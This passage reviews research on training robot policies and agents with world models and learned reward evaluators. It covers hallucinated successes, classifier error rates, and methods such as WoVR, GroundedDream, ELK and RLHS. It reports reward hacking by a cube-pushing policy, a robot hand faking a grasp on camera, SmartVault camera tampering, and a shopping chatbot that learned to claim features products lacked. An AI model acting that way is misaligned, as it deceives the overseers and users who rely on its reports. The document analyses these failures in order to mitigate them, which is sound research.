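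A world model can also help when an agent is choosing what to do. In DREAMSTEER, a VLM ranks the imagined results of thirteen candidate movements. Wu and colleagues trace this idea to earlier reinforcement learning agents that simulated possible futures before acting. WEAVER, a world model mentioned in *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), predicts rewards along with images and supports both planning during a task and generating training data.

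The two uses differ in how soon the world model's mistakes can be corrected. If DREAMSTEER picks a movement because the world model wrongly predicted a successful grasp, the robot misses the object, takes new pictures and chooses again. The policy that proposed the movement stays the same. During training in generated video, the policy gets no new pictures of the real scene. It keeps practicing whatever the world model shows as successful, and the designers may discover the problem only when they run the policy on a real robot.

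### One model for the picture and the verdict

World-VLA-Loop builds on Cosmos-Predict 2, a video model from Nvidia. Before further training, the model often showed the robot grasping an object even when the commanded movements would have missed it. Most public robot recordings show successes, so they contain few narrow misses for a video model to learn from.

Liu, Bai and colleagues therefore collected near misses, in which the robot almost completes the task but its hand is slightly out of place. They first trained the world model on 35,000 recordings of successes and failures on 23 simulated tasks. For each new task, they added about 50 of each.

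They also gave the world model a second output. Alongside the video, a small network reads the model's internal features and predicts whether the robot has succeeded. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{r}_t - r_t)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}}$ measures errors in the generated video, $r_t$ is the recorded success label at step $t$, $\hat{r}_t$ is the predicted one, and $\lambda$ sets how much the labels count. No separate evaluator has to watch the video.

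Adding near misses to the training data and training the model to predict success both made the generated video more accurate. On two simulated tasks and the real cup task, the video ended with the same result as the real recording in 90% to 92% of test cases. This fell to 54–66% without the near misses and 68–80% without the success prediction. Learning to tell success from failure apparently helped the model capture small details of contact that hardly affect the average pixel.

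On six tasks from LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tabletop tasks, practice in generated video raised the success rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points. The robot had more room to improve on two real tasks:

| Task | Before practice | After practice | After practice in a retrained world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push the cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

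For the last column, Liu, Bai and colleagues ran the improved policy on the real robot, added the recordings to the training data and trained the world model again. They then restarted from the original policy, so the further gain came from the better world model rather than from starting with an improved policy. But with 30 trials per task, the difference between 36.7% and 50.0% is only four more trials in which the robot put the cup on the plate.

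The cube task also produced a case of reward hacking. After the first round of practice, the policy tended to move the arm in front of the cube, because the world model didn't represent the positions accurately enough to show that this wouldn't work. After retraining on recordings of the policy's attempts, the world model handled such cases better, and the next policy pushed the cube more precisely.

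Training in a world model takes a lot of computation, though it spares people from having to reset real objects, such as a cup, thousands of times. Generating 24 frames for a batch of runs takes about six seconds on a node of H100 GPUs, and training a policy for one task takes 25 to 35 hours. Adapting the world model to a new task takes another four hours on eight GPUs.

### A correct judgment of a false picture

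Suppose a gripper closes a centimeter to the left of a banana. With a real robot, the banana would stay on the table. In generated video, the banana might rise with the gripper, and the policy, acting on those frames, would then carry it to the plate. An evaluator that reports success would be judging the video correctly, since it shows a banana on a plate. A person would also report success, so human ratings of imagined behavior wouldn't catch the world model's error either.

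*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls such mismatches between imagined and real outcomes hallucinations, and gives two reasons why they get worse during training. First, the world model builds each new stretch of video on frames it has already generated, so a small early error can grow. Second, as the policy improves, it makes movements that are rare in the world model's training data, so the predictions are less reliable. Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for exploiting the errors, because the reweighting rule that explained the drawer failures makes an imagined success that scores above average more common, whether or not it could really happen.

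Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, counted how often a world model showed a success when the real robot had failed. They took 50 short recordings of a robot handling an object, 20 of which were failures, fed the same movements to the world model and compared its predictions with the recordings. A model trained further on expert demonstrations alone showed a success in 11 of the 20 failures. After training on the robot's own attempts as well, it did so in only one, but it also showed a failure in four of the 30 real successes, up from two.

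A world model can also be badly wrong about a policy in an unfamiliar situation. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the world model's later training data. The policy then failed all 25 trials in the simulator. The world model predicted a 36% success rate before their improvements and 4% after them.

Hallucinated videos can look good. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of detecting hallucinations on 50 generated clips that people had labeled. A standard measure of image quality did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.31, because the hallucinated clips tended to have better image quality than the others. A designer who checks generated videos for blur or distortion could easily miss the ones that mislead the policy.

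### How many of the judged successes are real?

Even if every picture were correct, the evaluator would still make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends heavily on how good the policy is. GroundedDream uses a separate classifier to decide whether a run succeeded. On 500 simulator videos, the classifier was right 468 times. It recognized 268 of the 276 successes and mistook 24 of the 224 failures for successes.

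An accuracy of 93.6% sounds reassuring. But apply the same error rates to 1,000 attempts by a policy that succeeds only 5% of the time. The classifier accepts about 49 of the 50 successes and about 102 of the 950 failures, so roughly two-thirds of the judged successes are false. In general, the false share is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the policy's true success rate, $s$ is the fraction of successes that the classifier accepts (0.971 here), and $f$ is the fraction of failures that it accepts (0.107). At $p = 0.5$ the false share is about 10%, and at $p = 0.9$ it is just over 1%.

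The share of rewards that are classifier mistakes is therefore highest when the policy has the most to learn. GroundedDream's simulated policies started well above a 5% success rate, averaging 53.3% on three tasks. But World-VLA-Loop's cup policy started at only 13.3%, and one of WoVR's policies at 13.8% on a set of long tasks.

The calculation assumes that the error rates stay fixed. A very weak policy may fail so obviously that the classifier rarely mistakes its failures for successes, which would shrink the false share. Training could increase that share by making the most convincing failures more common. GroundedDream's scoring rule may add to this risk. For tasks of about twelve seconds, the classifier scores 45 overlapping clips and averages the two highest scores, so about half a second that looks like success can earn the full reward.

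False pictures add to the false successes. Let $h$ be the fraction of real failures that the world model shows as successes. A failed attempt can then earn a reward if the picture is false and the classifier reads it correctly, or if the picture is true and the classifier misreads it. The combined rate is

$$f' = h\,s + (1-h)\,f$$

A rough illustration can take the classifier's error rates from GroundedDream and the world model's from VLAW, including how often the world model shows a success as a failure. This assumes that the classifier is as accurate on generated video as on simulator video.

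| Policy's true success rate | False share with correct pictures | With a world model trained on demonstrations and the robot's own attempts | With a world model trained on demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 77% | 92% |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 39% |

For the weak policy, only about one in four judged successes would be real, even with the better world model. These policies still improved in practice, so the real error rates may have been lower. A policy can also improve when many of its training rewards are false, as happened with the drawer robots.

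### Reducing false pictures

Errors build up as the world model generates more frames, so one remedy is to generate fewer. WoVR starts some practice runs from recorded frames shortly before the point where the policy usually fails. The world model then has to predict only the decisive part of the task, such as the grasp, and not the arm's whole approach. The designers choose one such starting point for each task.

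WoVR+ extends this to tasks with several stages, such as packaging a phone. If a policy completed each of four stages 70% of the time (an invented figure), only 34% of its full runs would reach the last stage, and only after a long stretch of generated video. WoVR+ instead starts practice runs from recorded states, equally often at each stage, and rewards the completion of that stage. Success at phone packaging rose from 30% to 75%. However, the designers have to divide the task into stages, and record starting states and supply a separate reward for each one.

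WoVR also updates the world model as the policy changes. Jiang and colleagues first trained the world model on 1,500 rollouts from the original policy. As the policy practiced, its success rate in generated video could keep rising while its rate in the LIBERO simulator, which served as the real environment, lagged behind. They then collected 1,000 rollouts from the improved policy and trained the world model on those too. Afterward, the two rates agreed more closely.

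Which policy the rollouts came from mattered more than how many there were. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, the final success rate was 75.8% with 1,500 rollouts from the original policy and 77.5% with 2,500. When the last 1,000 of those 2,500 came from the improved policy instead, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

VLAW also alternates between real attempts and imagined practice, but it uses a simpler way to learn from the imagined runs, in which a VLM picks out the successful ones and the policy learns to imitate them. Over two rounds, the average success rate on five kinds of real task, including scooping peanuts and drawing a circle, rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. A policy that learned only from its successful real attempts reached 75.2%, so the imagined runs contributed 11.6 of the 40.8 points gained. They helped most with drawing a circle, where the original policy succeeded 22% of the time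 and real successes were scarce.

HaWMPO leaves the world model alone and pays less for video that looks unreliable. To train a detector, Chen and colleagues generated video for recorded movements and compared it with what the camera had actually seen. The detector learned to predict the size of the discrepancy from the generated video and the movements, so it can be used when no real recording exists. On the 50 clips that people had labeled, it reached an AUROC of 0.94. The reward then becomes

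$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

where $R$ is the evaluator's reward, $H$ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the value in the main comparison, a success with the worst possible score still gets 70% of the full reward, while an accurately imagined failure gets nothing. The discount therefore helps only when a hallucinated success is in the same group as a cleaner one. If the hallucinated success is the only rewarded run in its group, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the discount, and the policy learns from the run as though the video were perfect.

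This may be one reason the benefit was uneven. After 200 training steps, the penalty had raised success on one group of LIBERO tasks from 69.2% to 77.2% but lowered it on another from 64.0% to 61.6%. With $\alpha = 1$, success on the second group was 66.2%. So designers may have to tune the penalty for each kind of task, which requires testing the policy outside the world model.

GroundedDream attacks the pictures themselves. Liu, Zhu and colleagues take a recorded run and have the world model generate its own version from the same starting image and movements. A second network, the critic, learns to give recorded runs higher scores than generated ones. The difference

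$$\mathbb{E}[D(z, c)] - \mathbb{E}[D(\hat{z}, c)]$$

estimates how far apart the two kinds of run are. Here $D$ is the critic's score, $z$ and $\hat{z}$ are features of the recorded and generated videos, and $c$ stands for the starting image, the instruction and the movements. The world model then trains to shrink the difference.

The features come from V-JEPA 2, a video model that represents how a scene changes more than how it looks. The critic also compares several seconds at once, which matters because the fingers may hide an object while the gripper closes, and only the later lifting motion shows whether the grasp worked.

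With this training, the world model's error in object positions fell by 39.4%. Success on three simulated tasks rose from 53.3% to 90.0%, and on four real tasks from 31.0% to 51.0%. The training helped less with long tasks. The classifier's AUROC for telling successful movements from failed ones in generated videos was still only 0.665 for 25-second videos, compared with 0.849 for 12-second ones.

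To see what each remedy adds, it helps to compare it with practice in a world model that lacks the remedy:

| Remedy | Before practice | Practice without the remedy | Practice with the remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR: update the world model (two groups of simulated tasks) | 50.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% | New rollouts from the improved policy |
| WoVR: start near the critical moment (same tasks) | 50.0% | 79.7% | 82.5% | Recorded frames and a chosen starting point for each task |
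| HaWMPO: discount unreliable video (three groups of simulated tasks) | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% | A trained detector that runs on every stretch of video |
| GroundedDream: train against recorded outcomes (four real tasks) | 31.0% | 39.0% | 51.0% | Recorded runs and further training, which took one to two days on eight GPUs in simulation |

In the simulated studies, most of the improvement came from practicing in generated video, and the remedies added only a few points. On GroundedDream's real robot, however, the remedy accounted for more than half of the improvement, with 102 successes in 200 trials against 78 without it. This is the best-supported real-robot comparison of the three. HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 real-robot trials, against 29 for a version of WoVR, a difference that could easily be chance.

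All these methods still need real data, but training in imagination can make better use of it. WoVR used 2,500 rollouts for each group of simulated tasks, and GroundedDream used 80 real attempts per task. When Jiang and colleagues spent the same 2,500 rollouts on ordinary reinforcement learning without a world model, the average success rate on LIBERO rose from 40.5% to 44.6%, while WoVR reached 69.5%. On real robots, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one.

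### Which model made the mistake?

A designer who finds a false success needs to know whether to fix the world model or the evaluator. They can find out through comparisons that hold one of the two models constant, but not from the final policy's success rate.

The moved bowl is such a case. The true success rate was zero, but the same classifier gave a predicted rate of 36% on one world model's videos and 4% on the other's. At the error rate measured on simulator videos, classifier errors alone would have produced a rate of about 11%. Most of the false successes in the 36% therefore probably came from inaccurate videos, though each figure rests on only 25 runs.

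World-VLA-Loop makes the opposite comparison, holding the videos constant. Liu, Bai and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL whether the robot had succeeded in their generated videos. On one simulated task, 90% of the videos showed the correct outcome, but only 58% of Qwen3-VL's verdicts were correct. It must have misread at least 32% of the videos, so the evaluator was the main problem on this task. On the other two tasks, Qwen3-VL was right 84% of the time, and 90% to 92% of the videos showed the correct outcome.

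Surprisingly, a Qwen model still worked fairly well as the reward for training. Policies trained on its outputs reached 93.9% and 88.0% on the two simulated tasks, compared with 97.9% and 91.9% when the reward was the world model's own success prediction. Both policies had started at 73.9%. An evaluator's overall accuracy doesn't show which mistakes it makes, and some mistakes do little harm to training.

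VLAW measured both models, but less cleanly. In a test on 40 runs, Guo and colleagues' VLM accepted 8 of the 18 failures as successes when asked for a simple yes or no. False successes became much rarer when they counted a run as a success only if the VLM gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They don't specify whether the runs were real or imagined, so the result can't show how well the VLM judges generated video.

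The most direct test of the combined error also comes from GroundedDream. Liu, Zhu and colleagues took 4,608 imagined runs from different stages of training, repeated the same movements in the simulator and compared the results with the imagined runs' rewards. With their improved world model, agreement (macro-F1) rose from 70.0% at the start of training to 86.2% at the end, compared with 80.3% at the end for the world model without their remedy.

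On the 500 simulator videos, the classifier's macro-F1 works out to 93.5%, so judging imagined runs appears much harder than judging recorded ones. But the imagined runs came from a single task, and macro-F1 also depends on how common successes are. The improvement during training may likewise reflect a changing mix of successes and failures as well as better predictions.

Separating the errors would require three labels for each imagined run: what happens when the robot repeats the movements, what a person sees in the generated video, and what the evaluator reports. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared the robot's results with the evaluator's reports for the 4,608 runs. They also checked generated videos by hand for 60 recorded runs and found that their remedy made the videos show grasping and carrying more accurately. Because these were different runs, the results don't show what share of the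 false rewards came from each model.

In World-VLA-Loop, errors in the video and in the success prediction may not be separable even in principle, because both come from the same internal features. Liu, Bai and colleagues count the close agreement between the two as evidence that the reward is reliable. But if those features represent a grasp as successful when it would really have missed, the video will show the cup in the gripper and the model will predict success. A separate evaluator would judge the same false video, but the grasp would fail if a real robot repeated the movements.

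## What if the prediction is accurate but the person is wrong?

Suppose the learned world model correctly predicts what would happen, and the learned approval predictor returns exactly the rating the overseer would give. The agent can still do something the overseer doesn't want, because people misread what they see and misjudge what will follow from it.

Let $V(x)$ be the rating the overseer would give to a rollout $x$ if they knew all the relevant facts, $J(x)$ the rating they actually give, and $\hat{R}(x)$ the predicted rating. Then

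$$\hat{R}(x) - V(x) = \big[\hat{R}(x) - J(x)\big] + \big[J(x) - V(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the predictor's error and the second is the person's. Robometer's high scores for opening the wrong drawer belong in the first, since anyone watching closely would have seen which drawer moved. More ratings or a larger network can reduce the predictor's error but not the person's, because the training data contain $J$ and never $V$. The predictor averages out people's random mistakes, but if most people make the same mistake about the same scene, it learns that mistake.

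### The robot hand

OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known example in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object. People judged it from video, where depth was hard to make out. The robot learned to hold its empty hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

The robot learned this behavior by trial and error, without knowing anything about the people rating it. Because the behavior looked right on camera, a perfect predictor of the ratings would have rewarded it too. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people estimate depth, which improved their judgment without changing the prediction method.

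Christiano and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem in the video game Pong, where the judgments were right but the predictor was wrong. A program compared the clips using the game's real score, so the judgments were all correct. But when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. Comparing clips of the agent's newer behavior throughout training fixes this kind of error. With the robot hand, fresh comparisons would only have added more judgments in favor of the fake grasp.

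Their predictor did allow for human error, but only for the random kind. It assumed that people answer 10% of comparisons by tossing a coin, so the chance that they prefer one clip to another is

$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the clips' rewards. Suppose that 90% of raters prefer a fake grasp to an honest attempt that hasn't reached the object yet (an invented figure). Solving for $\Delta$ gives $\ln 17$, or about 2.8 in favor of the fake. Without the allowance for coin tosses it would be $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The correction for careless raters makes a shared mistake count for more, because the predictor treats some of the people who saw through the trick as careless.

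Anything that raters can't see also drops out of the reward. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalize large forces at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because nobody can see such forces in a video. In the game Q\*bert, an agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, while one trained on comparisons computed from the score eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. They suspect that the short clips confused people. (Human judgment can also beat the official score. In a racing game, raters gave credit for getting closer to other cars, and the agent learned to pass them better than one trained on the score with a comparable algorithm.)

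### A bridge, or what people labeled a bridge

Depth lines help once somebody has noticed the problem. A more general approach is to score what the world model represents instead of the agent's camera images. Everitt and colleagues suggested something similar for an agent that tapes pictures to its lens. Demski considers this approach in *Stable Pointers to Value II* for a classifier that learns from labeled examples what counts as building a bridge. Such a classifier should reject a video of a bridge, even if no training example covered that trick.

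But the labels fit two ideas of which situations count. Under $h_B$, a situation counts if it contains a properly built bridge. Under $h_L$, it counts if people recorded it for this system's training and labeled it as a bridge. On the training examples, $h_L$ makes no errors, because it matches the labels by definition. The intended idea, $h_B$, makes one error for each mislabeled example, so $h_L$ always fits at least as well.

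More labels can't count against $h_L$. A designer can show the classifier a video screen displaying a bridge and label it "not a bridge," which counts against the hypothesis that anything that looks like a bridge on camera is one. But an example would count against $h_L$ only if people had labeled it both as a bridge and as not a bridge.

Demski's argument doesn't show that a real learner would settle on $h_L$. "Bridge" may well be the simpler idea, and learning methods often favor simple ideas. However, labeling mistakes eat into this advantage. Suppose that 2% of the labels are wrong. A learner that sticks with $h_B$ has to treat those labels as noise, which costs

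$$-0.98\log_2 0.98 - 0.02\log_2 0.02 \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}$$

per label, or about 1,400 bits over 10,000 labels. If describing $h_L$ takes fewer than 1,400 bits more than describing $h_B$, a learner that trades fit against simplicity will choose $h_L$, and further labels of the same quality will only increase its lead. This assumes that the world model represents the labeling itself, which becomes more plausible as the model gets better.

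Demski suggests that people could classify made-up examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is around to label anything. For those bridges, $h_B$ gives the answer yes and $h_L$ gives no, so people's answers would distinguish the two. But they would need to understand the situations that the AI's world model describes, and Demski regards explaining those models to people as a large problem of its own.

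### What the camera shows and what the model knows

The SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond, raises a similar problem for a planning agent. People might rate the predicted video of an action highly even though the action replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that a model must in some sense represent the tampering to predict what the camera would show afterward. They ask how to extract that information from the model.

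The obvious method is to give the world model a second output, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People supply the correct answers in easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can tell what happened. The hope is that the reporter will then answer honestly in hard cases.

It might learn either of two methods. A direct translator looks up what the world model represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

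| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training questions resemble the first two rows and people answer them all correctly, both reporters get a perfect score. If people make even one mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake. Although it predicts human judgments with zero error, an agent that plans with it will still hack the camera whenever that is easier than guarding the diamond.

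More cameras would help, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on this, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat every sensor, and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system.

In early 2022, their organization, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better training methods and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main types of proposal and gives a counterexample to each. One proposal starts from a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The thief raises it in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames and the video no longer shows it being raised. A direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the last two attempts, but a human simulator abruptly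 switches from "stolen" to "safe." Designers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world model's internal state has barely changed.

The counterexample is a world model that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly. The organization wanted methods that work even in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to show that a method could fail. Counterexamples like this don't establish how often an ordinary network trained this way would become a human simulator.

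### Same goal, different feedback

In all these cases, people are mistaken about what has happened. They can also be mistaken about how the world works, and so about what will happen next. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 211 participants, run to find out how much such beliefs change people's feedback.

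Participants helped a character named Elfie the Elf plan routes to a cookie across maps full of holes. They all had the same goal of reaching the cookie without falling in. The researchers randomly assigned them to maps that looked grassy or icy, and then to one of two messages. One said the ground was stable and the edges completely safe. The other said the ground was extremely slippery and Elfie could slip off an edge. Participants then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes, and gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to replan. They never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't find out whether the message was true.

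The best route to a goal can depend on whether the ground is slippery. To compute the best routes, the researchers subtracted 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, any tile beside a hole carries a one-in-three chance of slipping in, so stepping on one loses about 33 points on average, and a 30-step detour to avoid it is worthwhile. On stable ground, the same detour wastes 30 points. The trial measured whether each person's feedback was closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground.

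All effects here are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean more perceived danger or more cautious feedback.

| Effect | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" message on perceived danger | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Each extra unit of perceived danger on feedback | +0.45 | +0.36 |
| "Safe" message on feedback, through perceived danger | −0.59 (95% interval −0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
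| "Safe" message on feedback, in other ways | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The message moved people's feedback by about one standard deviation on both kinds of map (the sum of the last two rows). Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on the kind of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not have helped.

Because the messages were assigned at random, they almost certainly caused the change in feedback. It's less certain how much of the change came through beliefs. The trial didn't randomize perceived danger itself, and some participants may have treated the message as an instruction, although the researchers had worded it as a description of the ground to discourage this. Most participants were undergraduates, and the messages were much blunter than everyday misconceptions. No one trained an agent on the feedback, but if the ground is firm and a learner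 assumes that people know this, it could mistake their caution for a dislike of edges. The agent would then take the long way around even where everyone agrees the edge is safe.

### Modeling what the evaluator believed

The learner could avoid this conclusion if it knew that people thought the ground was slippery. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to build such knowledge into the interpretation of feedback. In simplified form, suppose that the value of a behavior $x$ depends on features $\phi_j(x)$, such as whether a program works or has a security hole, and that the evaluator gives each feature a weight $w_j$. The evaluator can only respond to the features they believe are present, $b_j(x)$. So

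$$V(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x), \qquad J(x) = \sum_j w_j\,b_j(x)$$

Ordinary reward learning in effect treats $b$ and $\phi$ as the same. Lang and Forré instead use the believed features to work out the weights, then apply those weights to what really happened.

One of their examples is code with a vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator values a working program at 1 and a security hole at −3. If a program works but has a hole that the evaluator misses, the evaluator rates it 1. A learner that detects the hole and assumes that the evaluator did too infers that holes don't matter to the evaluator. A learner with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs infers nothing about holes from this rating. If the evaluator then spots a hole in another working program and rates that program −2, this second learner can infer the weight of −3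 and apply it to the hole that the evaluator missed.

This only works if the evaluator notices a hole at least once. More generally, the ratings can't distinguish the weights $w$ from $w + \delta$ if

$$\sum_j \delta_j\, b_j(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every rated } x$$

The ambiguity is harmless if $\sum_j \delta_j\,\phi_j(x)$ is also zero for every behavior the agent might choose. Otherwise, the learner may assign the wrong value to something the evaluator never knew was there. Extra ratings remove the ambiguity only if they cover situations where the evaluator's beliefs are different.

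The proposal requires designers to know which features people care about and what each evaluator believed about each thing they rated. Errors in the belief model can do harm in either direction. For example, if designers model people as having missed a defect that they saw and didn't mind, the learner will ignore good evidence that the defect is harmless. Shaheen and colleagues could ask participants about a single risk on a simple map, but asking about everything an evaluator assumes while reading a long program is hardly feasible. The agent also needs the true features $\phi_j$ to apply the weights. For the SmartVault, that means having the direct translator, which nobody knows how to train reliably.

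Lang and Forré relax one of these requirements. The belief model can be inexact as long as it is rich enough to reproduce both the evaluator's ratings and the values behind them. They suggest building one from a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and may already represent many human concepts. They haven't tested this. A richer model also has more weights to determine, so it may need more varied ratings.

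### Judging after the consequences

It may be easier to correct the evaluator's beliefs than to model them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) by showing evaluators the simulated consequences of an AI's advice before asking for a rating.

Their main test was a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and prefers the cheapest one that has it. Only the chatbot can see the features of the three products. The true value is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchased product lacks the feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. In the ordinary version of training, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In the hindsight version, the customer first learns from a world model whether the purchased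 product has the feature. During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the world model.

When trained on immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its average rating, on a scale from −1 to 1, reached 0.97, while the true value of its advice fell to −0.71. When it was trained on ratings given in hindsight, its average rating was only 0.41, but the true value of its advice was 0.18.

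Liang, Hu and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way. These people rated the service once before and once after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
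| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people couldn't tell the helpful chatbot from the misleading one until they saw what they had bought, so even a perfect predictor of their immediate ratings would have been useless for choosing between the two chatbots.

The simulated outcome can also be wrong. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that this does limited damage if the world model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. They suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that a false claim about a television can't make the simulated television better. When they replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own much smaller and less accurate one, the true value fell from 0.18 to 0.12. The margins of error overlapped, and the result was still far above −0.71.

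This removes the incentive to make false claims about a product, but some incentives to exploit the simulation remain. If the world model wrongly represents a certain television as having 8K resolution, a chatbot can still get good ratings by persuading customers to buy it. The risk of exploitation is greater with a planning agent, because the world model takes the agent's own actions as input. The agent can search directly for actions whose consequences the world model mispredicts, as the policy trained in generated video did when it learned to move its arm in front of the cube.

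The simulation also has to run for long enough. If rewards lie within a range of size $\Delta r$ and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, then stopping after $N$ steps can misstate the difference between two policies by up to

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,\Delta r}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a simulation of 100 steps could still miss 36% of the largest possible difference. The bound covers only what happens after the simulation stops and assumes the simulated steps are correct.

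Even an accurate simulation shows only the consequences of what the customer did. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only a $950 model qualified, although a $770 model also had them. The customer bought the $950 model, learned that its racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain. Liang, Hu and colleagues also trained a version in which the evaluator sees the full information about every product, which would expose this omission. The household robot that secretly replaces a broken vase is harder to catch by simulating consequences, since an accurate simulation of the evening shows an intact vase and a contented owner.

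## Which safeguards limit exploitation, and what do they cost?

One safeguard is to show people the simulated consequences of an action. Others change which behavior people rate, how much the agent trusts an uncertain score, how hard it optimizes, or how many steps ahead it plans. Errors can come from the approval predictor, the world model or the person, and each safeguard helps with only some of them. Each also takes human time or computation, or reduces performance.

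### Asking about imagined behavior

If people rate only what a robot has already done, they may not see an action that the reward model overrates until the robot carries it out. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed looking for such actions in imagined behavior. Their method, ReQueST, learns a world model from recordings of random actions and uses it to generate this behavior. A person labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. After several rounds, an agent plans with the world model and the predicted rewards.

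Random imagined behavior would waste most of the person's time, so ReQueST searches for behavior that meets one of four criteria:

| The search looks for | Reason |
|---|---|
| The most disagreement among the networks | The person's answer is likely to change the predictions |
| The highest predicted reward | Some of this behavior may be overrated |
| The lowest predicted reward | The training data may contain too few dangerous situations |
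| The least resemblance to behavior already labeled | Early in training, the networks' disagreement is a poor guide to what they don't know |

Searching for high predicted reward limits exploitation the most. In the invented kitchen example, the system would show the owner an imagined orange mug in the middle of the shelf and ask about it while the real mugs were still on the counter.

A search like this can also produce pictures that make no sense. ReQueST therefore looks for the rollout $\tau$ that maximizes

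$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is one of the criteria, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the rollout under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the rollout must be. The best setting varied. In a car-racing game, ReQueST did best when it showed only rollouts that the world model could produce. In a navigation task, the agent started training far from a trap and later had to start right beside it. Realistic rollouts from the training position rarely reached the trap, so ReQueST had to show unrealistic ones.

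On the navigation task, ReQueST's predictor learned to identify every unsafe state before the agent had visited any, and the agent then always avoided the trap. Agents trained on ratings of their real behavior failed 75% of the time. However, a program generated the labels from the true reward, so they contained no human errors.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with people. An agent with a first-person camera had to eat three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide training data for the world model. Contractors spent another ten hours watching clips generated by the world model and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. They rated 500 random clips, then 200 clips that the predictor scored especially high or low.

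The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The contractors caused all of ReQueST's training falls. The ordinary agent learned to eat all three apples, but fell more than 900 times even in the best case.

Contractors had rated the agent by its distance from the nearest apple, so the agent could have maximized the predicted score by walking up to an apple and standing there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-coded bonus for making the apple disappear.

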